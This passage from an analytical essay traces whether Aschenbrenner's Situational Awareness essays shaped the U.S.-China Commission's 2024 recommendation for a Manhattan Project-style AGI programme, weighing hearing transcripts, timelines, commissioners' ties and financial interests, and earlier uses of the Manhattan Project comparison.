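The two texts also draw different conclusions from some of the same facts about Chinese chips. Both discuss Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes with a 7-nanometre process, some years behind the best. Situational Awareness says that "7nm is enough" and that China might well produce such chips on a large scale within a few years. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded that China on its own was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips with current technology, partly because so many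 of the chips come out faulty. The staff who wrote this evidently had other sources. This difference does not rule out that a commissioner had read the essays, but it makes it unlikely that the people who researched the Commission's chapter used Aschenbrenner's chapter on China as a working document.

### Citations

The Commissioners cited no source for the recommendation, but that is almost no evidence of whether the essays played a part, because none of the recommendations in the chapter has a note. The numbered notes begin only in the introduction, which comes after the recommendations.

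The chapter discusses AI on pages 180 to 206, and neither the text nor the footnotes there name Aschenbrenner or his essays. They do name many other people, including think tank researchers, technology analysts, journalists and witnesses from the Commission's hearings, so the staff were willing to credit individuals with ideas. But the staff were writing about chips, cloud computing, data and military uses of AI, where a former OpenAI employee's forecast of AGI had no obvious place. They cited no one on AGI because the subject never comes up, so they did not pass over Aschenbrenner in particular.

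### A recommendation without an analysis

The full 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend racing to build it. The chapter doesn't cover when AGI might arrive, what it would do for the country that had it, or why private companies could not be left to build it.

The chapter also gives no evidence that China was trying to build AGI, although Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing to do so. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote that the Chinese government wanted AI for economic growth and for its armed forces. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and a 2024 initiative called for integrating digital technology into the rest of the economy. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from part of 2020, 119 appeared to concern AI directly, mostly for self-driving vehicles, surveillance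 and reconnaissance.

The project in the chapter that most resembles a Chinese crash programme is "Eastern Data Western Computing", which moves data centres to western provinces where land and electricity are cheap. By June 2024 it had received about $6.2 billion from the government and more than $28.4 billion from other sources. Its purpose, however, is to supply computing power for the whole economy. The chapter also says that the United States led in AI models, that one Chinese executive put his country's firms at least two years behind, and that censorship might hold Chinese models back.

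In the chapter, the Commissioners don't give an argument connecting all this to a race for AGI. They open by claiming that whoever leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power, and they say AI could reshape that balance. But they include equally grand claims about other technologies, quoting an expert who thinks the country with "quantum supremacy" will dominate the global system and a Chinese official who said that China would win the twenty-first century through biology. They also recommended federal investment in quantum technology and biotechnology, but did not call for a Manhattan Project for either. A general belief in the importance of technology therefore does not explain why they singled out AGI or put it first.

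The chapter also makes mistakes about AI. It refers to "OpenAI's generative model ChatGPT-3", which never existed. OpenAI launched the ChatGPT chatbot with a model called GPT-3.5. The chapter calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and says that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text", which has no clear meaning. Its definition of AGI sets two different standards in one sentence. These errors suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge of AI checked the draft.

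The Commission could confuse a chatbot with the model behind it and still be right that AGI would transform military power. Such mistakes are a better reason to doubt its technical judgements, such as how close AGI is or what would count as having it. They are also weak evidence about its sources. The essays would have shown an attentive reader the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-4, so whoever wrote the discussion of AI probably had not studied them closely, though different people may have written the recommendation.

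The gap between the recommendation and the chapter makes that quite likely. The research behind most of the chapter's recommendations is easy to find. For example, about two pages on Chinese humanoid robots support the proposal to restrict them. The AGI recommendation is an exception, and so is the recommendation to keep Chinese investors off the boards of US technology start-ups, which the chapter's accounts of AI, quantum technology and biotechnology don't discuss. But the recommendation on investors includes its own reasons, that board members see sensitive information and could pass it on, while the AGI recommendation includes none.

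The chapter doesn't explain what AGI is or who is trying to build it, as it should if the proposal had grown out of the staff's research. More likely, someone brought the proposal in from outside that research, perhaps after the staff had written much of the chapter. That would support the claim that the essays influenced the Commission, because it would remove one of the main rival explanations. But the chapter would have the same gap whether the proposal came from a commissioner who had read Aschenbrenner, one who had talked to the head of an AI company, or one who had been thinking about AGI for years.

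There may also have been an analysis that the public never saw. According to the letter at the front of the USCC's report, the Commissioners received classified as well as unclassified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. The briefing topics listed in the letter include Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese surveillance from above, but not AI, though the list gives only examples. An intelligence briefing about a Chinese AGI programme could explain why the Commissioners recommended a race for which their published chapter gives no evidence.

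## The dates, from the February 2024 hearing to the November report

If the AGI proposal came from outside the staff's research, the Commission's calendar may help show when it arrived. The first hearing for the 2024 report, on technology, took place four months before Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness. Its transcript is the best public evidence of how the Commissioners thought about AI before they could have read the essays.

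### The hearing of 1 February

Commissioners Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel chaired the hearing, which had panels on Chinese information technology, on military AI and quantum science, and on commercial technology. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript, records Helberg opening by calling AI "a factory for intelligence" and "a system that can solve any puzzle". His language is fairly close to the "all cognitive domains" of the November recommendation, but his examples were separate tasks, such as predicting a chess move or finding tanks in a satellite image. He did not predict that one system would soon match people at everything.

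Helberg already thought the United States was in a race with China and that a tie would be a defeat. China has about four times as many people, so he reasoned that if it matched the United States in technology and productivity, its economy could be four times as large, and perhaps its military too. He wanted "technology dominance" to be America's "north star".

Neither he nor Wessel used the terms AGI, superintelligence or Manhattan Project in their opening statements. The terms are also absent from the testimony of the two witnesses who spoke most directly about Chinese AI, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank) and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Helberg and the five commissioners who were not chairing did not use them when questioning the military and commercial panels either.

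Stokes came closest to the subject. He compared AI with electricity and railways, and wrote that most of its effects would at first be "incremental and narrow" but that some could later be "revolutionary and general". By this he meant that AI might change many parts of warfare at once, which would not require a single system that could do all intellectual work.

Their silence about a state programme matters most where a witness had a clear opening to propose one. Helberg asked Stokes how the United States should respond to China's military use of AI, then asked him to say more about improving America's own capabilities. Stokes replied that the Defense Department already had initiatives under way and needed to fit the technology into its institutions and find the right people. His written recommendations were to constrain China's progress without self-defeating measures, build and test American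 military AI, shape international rules, talk to Beijing about risks and gather better intelligence. Luong asked for better assessments of Chinese technology, carefully drawn limits on American investment and more work with allies.

Proposals for industrial support concerned other technologies. Jeffrey Nadaner, who testified about batteries, wanted tariffs and tax credits. He preferred tax incentives to subsidies because they leave the important decisions to entrepreneurs. Helberg asked Michelle Rozo, a biotechnology expert, whether the government should consider a new "defense bio force" against biological attack, and she took no position. So at least one commissioner was interested in large new federal projects before the essays came out, though the one he raised was unrelated to AGI.

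Stokes also briefly made the argument found in Aschenbrenner's *Lock Down the Labs*. He wrote that protecting American algorithms and data from Chinese espionage "will be critical", and that AI companies would need better physical and cyber security. The Commissioners had received this argument in February and still didn't mention secrecy in their AGI recommendation. The omission is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that nobody involved had read Aschenbrenner.

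On the day of the report's release in November, Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, as Martina and Tong (2024) reported in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*. He had given much the same reason in February, but the goal of AGI and the call for a crash programme to reach it were new.

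The weight of the February silence depends on how likely a commissioner who already had the idea would have been to mention it. The hearing was about China, and a commissioner might have saved a proposal about American AI for a private meeting. If such a commissioner had a 50% chance of raising it, silence would be twice as likely from one who got the idea later, a likelihood ratio of only 2. The transcript also lists only seven commissioners. It does not list Carte Goodwin, Michael Kuiken, Leland Miller, Cliff Sims or Jonathan Stivers, who are among the twelve named in the November report, so the hearing doesn't show what any of them thought.

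### The rest of the Commission's year

The second hearing, on 1 March, was about unsafe consumer products. The letter at the front of the USCC's report lists four more hearings, on China's ability to keep American forces at a distance, China and the Middle East, economic strategy, and Chinese stockpiling for a conflict. Of these, only the one on economic strategy had technology in its title. Commissioners also travelled to Taiwan and Japan and visited three American military commands. The letter describes the report as "current as of October 11, 2024", which gives a rough cutoff date for its contents.

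| Date in 2024 | Event | Days from 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Commission's technology hearing | 253 before |
| 4 June | Aschenbrenner publishes the essays | 129 before |
| 12 September | OpenAI releases its first reasoning model | 29 before |
| 17 September | Senate hearing with AI insiders | 24 before |
| 11 October | Commission's report is current to this date | 0 |
| 5 November | Presidential election | 25 after |
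| 19 November | Commission publishes the report | 39 after |

The essays therefore had a little over 18 weeks to affect the report, ample time for a commissioner to read the 165 pages or for a member of staff to summarise them. But they could have shaped the recommendation only before the Commissioners settled it, which may have been much earlier than 11 October. If the Commissioners settled it on 1 August, the essays had been out for 58 days, and if they settled it on 1 September, 89 days.

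### When the Commissioners drafted the recommendation

Chairman Robin Cleveland and Vice Chair Reva Price signed the letter, which includes no dates for when the Commissioners drafted their recommendations or voted on them. At the launch, Cleveland (2024, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*) said that the Commissioners had voted on which ten of the 32 recommendations were particularly important, but she gave no date for that vote either.

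The Commissioners were already looking for ideas in February. Wessel said he hoped the hearing would provide potential recommendations, and Price asked a witness how large an investment the Commission should propose to Congress for dealing with AI-generated content. The witness had no figure. But the Commissioners may not have chosen among the ideas they collected before the summer, and the usual drafting date is unknown.

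The report's introduction mentions China's first test of an intercontinental ballistic missile into the South Pacific in more than 40 years, which took place on 25 September, so somebody was still revising the introduction within about two weeks of the closing date. Yet the introduction mentions AI only once, in a list of industries that China wants to dominate, and never mentions AGI. It calls for a coalition of like-minded countries with closer trade and investment policies, and describes a coordinated effort to build that coalition as "an essential step".

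Cleveland left the AGI proposal out of her launch statement too. She said the year's technology recommendations dealt with export controls, controls on imported communications technology, reviews of outbound investment and coordination with partners. The AGI proposal, which was first on the Commission's list, fits none of these. She may have left it to Price, who was to speak next about security.

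These omissions would make sense if the proposal arrived after the people writing the summaries had chosen their themes. They would make just as much sense if a few commissioners cared a great deal about the proposal and the others merely accepted it. A late arrival would slightly favour the events of September as the proposal's cause, but a commissioner could still have read the essays in June and proposed the programme in late September.

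### What else happened before the text closed

Congress was already discussing AI when the essays appeared on 4 June 2024. That day, the Joint Economic Committee held a hearing on practical uses of AI, from automating healthcare paperwork to training language models on the Energy Department's scientific data, as Miller (2024) recorded in *Transcript*. Nearly a year earlier, in July 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee had spent a surprising amount of a hearing on whether AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*.

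The presidential campaign ran through the whole period. In July, allies of Donald Trump drafted an order that also compared AI efforts with the Manhattan Project. The Commission finished its text 25 days before the election, so its members did not know which administration would receive their proposal. That gave a bipartisan body some reason to prefer ideas that either candidate could adopt, such as a race with China.

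On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and was much better than its predecessors at mathematics and programming. Its release could have made AGI seem closer to a commissioner, regardless of Aschenbrenner's essays. That month OpenAI was also pressing the White House to support very large data centres. The practical half of the recommendation, which covers contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, resembles this request more closely than it resembles most of what Aschenbrenner wrote. The White House also met the heads of AI, chip and data-centre companies on 12 September. If the Commission's technology chapter refers to that meeting, the staff were still adding material on this subject with a month to go.

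### The Senate hearing of 17 September

Five days later, the same Judiciary subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside AI companies. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. One witness, Helen Toner of CSET, had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023.

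Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told the senators that AGI was "an entirely serious goal" for the scientists and engineers at these companies. Many of them thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. The shortest estimate matches Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. A commissioner who wanted a respectable source for the idea that AGI might be near could therefore have found one in Toner's Senate testimony, given 24 days before the report's closing date.

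Toner's conclusions were very different from Aschenbrenner's. She asked Congress to make AI companies disclose more about their training data and safety tests, to fund research on measuring AI, to support independent audits and to protect whistleblowers. She did not propose a government programme to build AGI, and she argued that China was "far from being poised to overtake the United States". A commissioner who took the idea from her testimony would have had to reject both her policies and her view of China, whereas one who took it from Aschenbrenner could have kept his general conclusion. This makes the essays a more likely source than the hearing, but only slightly, because people often accept an expert's facts and ignore the expert's advice. Helberg, for one, had believed in a technology race since at least February.

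The definitions of AGI at the hearing do not match the Commission's. Toner described AGI as AI "roughly as smart as a human". Another witness, former OpenAI employee William Saunders, quoted the company's definition in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024): "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Commissioners wrote of all cognitive domains and the sharpest human minds but did not mention autonomy or economic value, so they evidently found their wording somewhere else.

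Toner's testimony is more useful as evidence of the mood in Washington. She said that people in policy circles often treated talk of AGI as a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy. If she was right, the subject was still slightly embarrassing more than three months after the essays came out, despite the Senate hearings and summits of 2023. A commissioner could still have needed encouragement from the essays to put AGI at the top of a report, and Ivanka Trump's recommendation of them on social media that month makes this more plausible. But the essays had clearly not made the idea respectable everywhere. Toner may also have exaggerated the problem a little, since she was asking the senators to take AGI more seriously.

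### What the order of events can show

The essays came out before the Commission finished its report, so they could have influenced it. The same is true of the July draft order, OpenAI's new model and Toner's testimony. The silence on an AGI programme at the February hearing is evidence against the theory that the Commissioners had long wanted one, but it supports every explanation that begins between February and October about equally.

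A February proposal for a state-led race to AGI would have been far more informative. It could have come from a commissioner, or from a witness answering the Commission's written questions after the hearing. It would have refuted the claim that the essays gave the Commission the idea, but it would not have entirely ruled out Aschenbrenner's influence, because he was already talking about The Project by then.

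The case for the essays' influence would be stronger if a commissioner had dismissed AGI as remote in February and then argued for a crash programme in July. OpenAI's reasoning model and the September hearing could not explain such a change of mind, because both came after July.

A dated draft of the recommendation would be better still. A draft from before 4 June would rule out the published essays as its source. A draft from August would rule out the events of September, but would leave the essays, the July draft order and whatever the Commissioners had heard in private as possible sources. A draft from October would not rule out any of these.

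## The people who could have carried the idea

The Commission's report doesn't show who proposed the AGI programme, but Commissioner Michael Kuiken has since said that he did. In February 2025, Axios asked him and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, whether the recent success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made the matter feel more urgent. Kuiken replied with something he had told his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table".

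### Kuiken's account

His main argument was that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. He had also told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they had thought. To reach AGI, he said, the government would need contracts with AI companies, as it had needed them with industry for the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project.

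Kuiken's argument about surprise makes it less likely that a classified briefing on a Chinese AGI programme was behind the proposal. His colleagues received the same briefings, so if he had relied on secret evidence from them, he would hardly have needed to persuade his colleagues that the agencies might miss something. He could not have revealed such evidence to a journalist, but the argument he remembers making in private does not depend on it.

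Aschenbrenner gave similar reasons in the essays, and so would almost anyone who wanted a federal AI programme. Kuiken's answer to the interviewer's question about losing control of AGI is a better test of whether he drew on the essays. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a long lead has time to stop and check its systems. Kuiken said instead that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. Someone who had learned the case for a government project from the essays might well have given Aschenbrenner's answer. But Axios edited and condensed the conversation, so Kuiken may have given that answer in a part the editors cut.

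Late in 2025, in *The China Commission's Report*, an interview on the China policy podcast ChinaTalk, he said that Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg had worked with him on the AGI recommendation and that the Commission had been "way ahead of the curve". He did not say what either man contributed. Leland Miller, another commissioner, said on the same podcast that the commissioners "drive the agenda", while the staff do the research and often object when the evidence does not support a claim. A proposal from three commissioners could therefore reach the top of the list without any research behind it if the staff did not object or the commissioners overruled them.

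Kuiken does not mention Aschenbrenner or the essays in the ChinaTalk interview or in the excerpt that Axios published. This is only weak evidence against their influence, because neither interviewer asked where he got the idea. If a commissioner who took the idea from the essays would say so unprompted in one such interview out of five, Kuiken's silence in the first interview has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. His silence in the second adds little, since people who leave out a source once tend to do so again. Someone who is proud of having had an idea early also has some reason not to name a writer who had it earlier.

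### Kuiken's years in the Senate

Kuiken had long worked on the subjects the recommendation covers. According to Axios' *Schumer loses longtime national security adviser* (2024), he spent more than 12 years with the Senate Armed Services Committee and more than five as national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. The committee writes the annual defence bill, so he would have known about multiyear contracts and probably about DX ratings. Aschenbrenner's chapters on government mention neither, and Kuiken's experience is enough to explain why the recommendation includes them.

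He was also used to large federal programmes. According to his official USCC biography, *Mike Kuiken*, he planned the legislative strategy for the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. He told ChinaTalk that an earlier version of that law would have put $100 billion into innovation, and that Americans had benefited for 80 years from investments the country made during the Second World War. Someone who thinks about research policy this way could easily come up with the Manhattan Project comparison himself.

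AGI was not new to Kuiken either. He had helped set up the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings in 2023 at which senators heard from the heads of AI companies and from their critics. Schumer was one of the four senators who asked for a better definition of AGI in May 2024. Kuiken left the Senate the week before they published that request, and Schumer said on the Senate floor that month that without him "we would be nowhere in preparing for the future of AI" in national security. An adviser with that reputation almost certainly knew what was in the senators' document. Aschenbrenner's essays could still have introduced him to the idea of a state-led race for AGI.

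The date of Kuiken's arrival matters more than any of this. USCC (2024) dated his biography as a commissioner 10 May, 25 days before the essays came out, and he is not in the transcript of the February hearing. The arrival of a new member with a strong interest in AI could therefore explain why the Commissioners were silent about AGI in February and enthusiastic in November, even if nobody changed their mind. AGI did appear in the first report Kuiken worked on, as this explanation would predict.

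It explains the timing better than it explains the proposal. Chip subsidies and meetings with executives are very different from a crash programme for AGI. If Kuiken first thought of such a programme after leaving the Senate, he did so while the essays were circulating in the AI industry, where he was beginning to make his living. In May 2024 he was still looking for private work. By 2025 he was advising the leaders of AI, investment and defence firms, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Michael Kuiken*, a biography for one of its events.

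### Helberg and the other commissioners

Helberg defended the recommendation on the day of its release. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters, adding that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously, as Martina and Tong reported. He suggested faster permits for data centres as an example of how government and industry could work together. Kuiken had argued only that China might surprise the United States. Nothing in the report supports Helberg's stronger claim.

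Helberg had called for a technological contest with China for years. He ran news policy at Google from 2016 to 2020, where he dealt with foreign governments that posed as American news outlets. His book *The Wires of War* (2021) urged Silicon Valley and the federal government to work together against China. House Speaker Kevin McCarthy liked the book and appointed him to the Commission, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. From 2023 he also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company, and ran the Hill & Valley Forum, an annual meeting of technology executives and members of Congress.

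A long interview shows what Helberg thought shortly before the essays appeared. The Israeli venture capital firm Aleph released *Jacob Helberg on the China Doomsday Scenario, the Dangers of Wokeism* (2024) on 17 June, but the host says Helberg's spring forum took place a week and a half earlier, so they apparently recorded it in May. Helberg described "an incredibly accelerating technological arms race" with China. He said there were many Chinese spies in Silicon Valley, and he recalled the industry board that helped the United States rearm for the Second World War. Aschenbrenner's essays discuss the same things, but Helberg held these views before the essays appeared.

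AI was only one item on Helberg's list, along with biotechnology, hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and space. When the host asked what he would do as the government's technology "czar", he proposed tariffs on Chinese hardware, tighter restrictions on Chinese software companies and fewer obstacles to the Pentagon's use of private technology. He also wanted a surge in manufacturing. He expected AI to help commanders decide faster and to put more robots on the battlefield, which is much less than Aschenbrenner expected of superintelligence. By May, Helberg already had the ideas of a race and a wartime mobilisation, but he was not proposing a national programme to build AGI. He could have got that idea from the essays over the summer, or from Kuiken.

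Helberg could also have got the idea from friends in Silicon Valley, where people had discussed it for years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, officiated at Helberg's 2018 wedding to Keith Rabois, a venture capitalist. OpenAI's stated purpose is to build AGI, so Helberg had known one of the most prominent advocates of AGI for at least six years when the essays came out.

The Revolving Door Project also reports that in 2024 Helberg and his associates drafted an executive order to undo President Biden's order on AI. The organization does not connect this draft with the July draft in which Trump's allies compared AI efforts with the Manhattan Project. If they are the same, Helberg was working with the comparison months before the Commission finished its report.

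Mascarenhas reported in *The Tech Insiders Who Could Join Trump's Orbit* that Trump chose him for a senior economic post before taking office. He became Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, and in December 2025 he launched Pax Silica, an American-led effort to build AI supply chains with friendly countries. In 2024 he had told Aleph that the most essential goods should come from American factories and many of the others from allied ones. Pax Silica is close to that idea and has much less in common with Aschenbrenner's Project.

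Little is publicly known about the role of Sims, who had worked in Trump's first White House. The other commissioners' remarks came too late to show whether they carried the idea. Schriver told Axios in 2025 that he would worry more if the United States were "asleep at the switch" as China surged ahead. Miller told ChinaTalk that China reaching AGI first was one possible nightmare. Both men evidently supported the goal by then, but neither said when or why he began to support it.

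### Aschenbrenner's circle

The people around Aschenbrenner were mostly AI researchers and investors. According to an October 2025 Fortune profile, his involvement in the effective altruism movement at Columbia led to a job at the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. One of his few colleagues there was Avital Balwit, who later became chief of staff to the head of the AI company Anthropic and got engaged to Aschenbrenner. The charity collapsed with Bankman-Fried's business in November 2022, and Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023.

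While Leopold Aschenbrenner was at OpenAI, he previewed themes from the essays in a talk to the whole company, a former employee told Fortune. OpenAI's staff heard part of the argument before the public did, and could have passed it on to people in Washington who never read the essays. A longtime expert on AI governance told the magazine that Aschenbrenner had taken "what was already common wisdom" inside the leading AI labs and packaged it well. Commissioners who knew people at those labs could have picked up much of the same thinking from them.

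Aschenbrenner said OpenAI really fired him over a memo in which he called its protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Either way, he cared a great deal about security, and anyone who discussed a government AGI project with him in mid-2024 would very probably have heard about it. The recommendation leaves security out, which is somewhat stronger evidence that he didn't brief a commissioner in person than that no commissioner read the essays quickly.

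At the front of the essays, Aschenbrenner thanked nine people by name "and many others" for formative discussions. The nine include Balwit, the forecaster Carl Shulman, several AI researchers and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, but no commissioner. He was thanking people who had shaped his thinking, so anyone he persuaded later would be unlikely to appear.

Aschenbrenner's fund brought him a different set of contacts. Its first backers included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Shulman became its director of research. Fortune also reported that Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers and that national security officials had passed the essays around, but it did not name any of them. The discussions it described were taking place in 2025, too late to affect the Commission's November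 2024 report.

### Grading the ties

The links between Aschenbrenner and the commissioners who worked on the recommendation vary considerably in strength. In the table, "documented contact" means that a source reports two people meeting or working together. A "shared acquaintance" is a third person who knew both. "Shared milieu" means only that they moved in the same circles or institutions.

| Tie | Grade | In place before 11 October 2024? |
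|---|---|---|
| Kuiken, Helberg and Sims worked on the recommendation together | Documented contact, but not with Aschenbrenner | Yes |
| Altman officiated at Helberg's wedding and ran the company that employed Aschenbrenner | Shared acquaintance | Yes |
| Kuiken joined an advisory council at Anthropic, where Balwit works for the chief executive | Shared acquaintance at most | Probably not |
| Kuiken was a fellow at Stanford when Aschenbrenner spoke there | Shared milieu | Yes, by 11 days |
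| Helberg's husband and Aschenbrenner's research director both once worked for Clarium Capital | Shared milieu | Yes |
| Helberg socialised with Donald Trump, whose daughter Ivanka shared the essays | Shared milieu | Yes |

None of these links is a documented contact between Aschenbrenner and a commissioner. The link through Altman is the strongest, but it mainly supports a rival explanation. If Helberg learned about AGI from Altman, the head of OpenAI, he didn't need to learn about it from Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired.

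Kuiken probably joined Anthropic's council well after the Commission had finished its report. His 2026 biography lists the seat, but in May 2024 he was still "exploring opportunities in the private sector". This timing weakens the Anthropic link to Aschenbrenner, which otherwise looks close because Balwit is engaged to him.

Aschenbrenner spoke about the essays at Stanford on 30 September 2024, and people could also watch online. Kuiken was a visiting fellow at the university's Hoover Institution, but visiting fellows don't attend every campus event, and he may have been on the other side of the country. Helberg's post at Stanford had ended in 2022, according to USCC's *Jacob Helberg*. The talk was also only 11 days before the report's closing date, which would have left very little time to write a new first recommendation.

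The last two ties are even weaker. Clarium Capital is an investment firm that belonged to Peter Thiel, and Rabois and Shulman may have worked there years apart. The Information reported that Helberg attended a dinner for about 20 people with Donald Trump and his son Eric in mid-2024. But Ivanka Trump's post about the essays was public, so any commissioner could have seen it without knowing her family.

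Ties of this kind are easy to find among so few people. Suppose 5,000 people work on AI, technology investment and technology policy in San Francisco and Washington, and each knows 200 of the others at random. Any two of them would share eight acquaintances on average, and the chance of their sharing none would be less than one in 3,000. They would almost certainly share one whether or not an idea passed between them, so finding a shared acquaintance is almost no evidence that one did (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The numbers are invented, and real acquaintances cluster by profession and city, but Helberg and Aschenbrenner both spent years around technology companies and investors, which makes a shared acquaintance still more likely.

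The people in a chain must also have passed on the case for a government AGI project. If each time there was a one in five chance of that happening, a chain with one intermediary, which has two steps, would succeed 4 per cent of the time. With two intermediaries, the figure falls below 1 per cent. There may be many such chains, and one of them may have worked, but that would show that the idea was in general circulation and do little to show that it came from Aschenbrenner.

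The same kind of search turns up closer ties to other possible sources. Helberg was a friend of Altman's. Kuiken had helped set up the Senate's meetings with AI executives, and he became an adviser to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington organisation focused on technological competition with China. Its head, Ylli Bajraktari, interviewed him at length in Memos to the President's *A Conversation with Mike Kuiken*. Personal ties alone would make OpenAI or SCSP a more likely source of the idea than Aschenbrenner.

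Commissioners did not need to know Aschenbrenner to read the essays, which were free online. Fortune reported that technology founders and investors shared them with great urgency, and Helberg was married to an investor and advised a technology company. It would be surprising if he had not heard of them by the autumn. The essays could have influenced the recommendation only if somebody who worked on it knew the argument in time. Somebody probably did, but many people who knew the essays that summer took nothing from them.

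### Financial interests

Aschenbrenner stood to gain if powerful people believed him. Fortune reports that he launched his investment fund at the same time as the essays. The fund bought shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies, which would be among the suppliers of a federal AGI programme. He was open about this. The summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the interview released with the essays, lists his plan for "an AGI investment firm" among its topics, and he told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that an investor could "maybe make 100x" if markets suddenly took AGI seriously.

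People who know Aschenbrenner disagree about his motives. Some former colleagues suspected that he had begun planning the fund while still at OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that many people agreed with his arguments but disapproved of stoking a race with China or raising money from the excitement. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate, saw the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to gain a credible voice in finance by putting his own money behind his forecast. Both accounts could be partly true. The fund gave him a reason to want officials to read the essays, but that is almost no evidence that he persuaded any commissioner, because he would have had the same reason if none of them had ever opened the essays.

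Helberg also had financial interests in AI. Shaw (2025), in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy*, reported that he had stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX and planned to keep hundreds of investments while in government. OpenAI was asking for more federal spending on AI when the Commission released its report. Helberg's investments gave him a reason to support the programme that had nothing to do with Aschenbrenner, so anyone who treats Aschenbrenner's fund as evidence for the essays' influence would have to treat those investments as evidence against it.

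## Other sources of the Manhattan Project comparison

Kuiken and Helberg could both have thought of the Manhattan Project without Aschenbrenner. American politicians have invoked it for half a century, and by the summer of 2024 people had applied it to AI, some to call for better weapons and others for research on making AI safe. The Commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, so an earlier use of the comparison could fully explain the recommendation only if it was also about AGI.

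### A cliché of American politics

In November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon called on Americans to end their dependence on foreign energy with the spirit of Apollo and the determination of the Manhattan Project. In 2005, Senate majority leader Bill Frist called for a Manhattan Project against infectious disease and biological weapons. Senator Lamar Alexander proposed one for clean energy in a 2008 speech at Oak Ridge, one of the original project's sites. In a December 2015 debate, Hillary Clinton said she hoped for something like a Manhattan Project to bring the government and technology companies together over encrypted messages. In May 2020, President Trump compared the federal Covid-19 vaccine programme to the Manhattan Project.

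These proposals share little except urgency and a role for the government. Clinton asked for not much more than cooperation, while Nixon wanted to transform the country's energy supply within seven years. Samuel Hammond, an economist who wanted a Manhattan Project for AI, admitted in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that "a Manhattan Project for X" was a political cliché that seldom deserved the hype.

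The phrase is therefore poor evidence of copying. Suppose a commission that wanted a crash programme for AGI would use the comparison 60 per cent of the time if its members had taken the idea from the essays, and 40 per cent of the time if they had not. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, so the match would raise the probability of copying from 50 to 60 per cent. These figures are guesses, but the second is unlikely to be very low, because American politicians also use the phrase for vaccines and text messages.

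The Commissioners did not use the Manhattan Project comparison in their proposals on quantum technology and biotechnology. If an earlier annual report had called for, say, a Manhattan Project for computer chips, that would suggest the phrase was part of the Commission's ordinary vocabulary. But Kuiken, who proposed the programme, joined only in May 2024, so his own habits of speech matter more. He named the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project together, as Nixon had.

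### Safety research, weapons and *Oppenheimer*

Hammond first made his proposal in Politico in May 2023, more than a year before the essays. Much of it concerned safety. Under the proposal, the leading AI companies would share their plans with officials in confidence, work together on safety research and carry out their riskiest training runs in government data centres cut off from outside networks. Academics would get access to the inner workings of large models.

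But Hammond also wanted the government to build models "far more powerful" than companies could then justify paying for. He gave $200 million as the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost and $24 billion as the cost of the original Manhattan Project in today's money, 120 times as much. He argued that with even a fraction of that money, the government could build such models years before companies could afford to, and find out what they would do. He cited forecasts of AGI by 2026 and thought superintelligence would be the next milestone.

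Hammond's plan resembles Aschenbrenner's Project in several ways, including the secure sites and the joint venture between the companies and the government. A proposal for a state programme to build the most powerful AI models was therefore already public in 2023. But Hammond hoped to "forestall the present arms-race dynamic" among the companies, and he did not mention China. A commissioner who worked from his article would have had to replace its goal of safety with that of winning a race against a foreign rival.

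Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), published three days after Hammond's follow-up, had an even more peaceful aim. It called for a "San Francisco Project" in which the best researchers would work together to solve the technical problem of safe AI before anyone created AGI, which it treated as a danger. It expressly excluded building a weapon.

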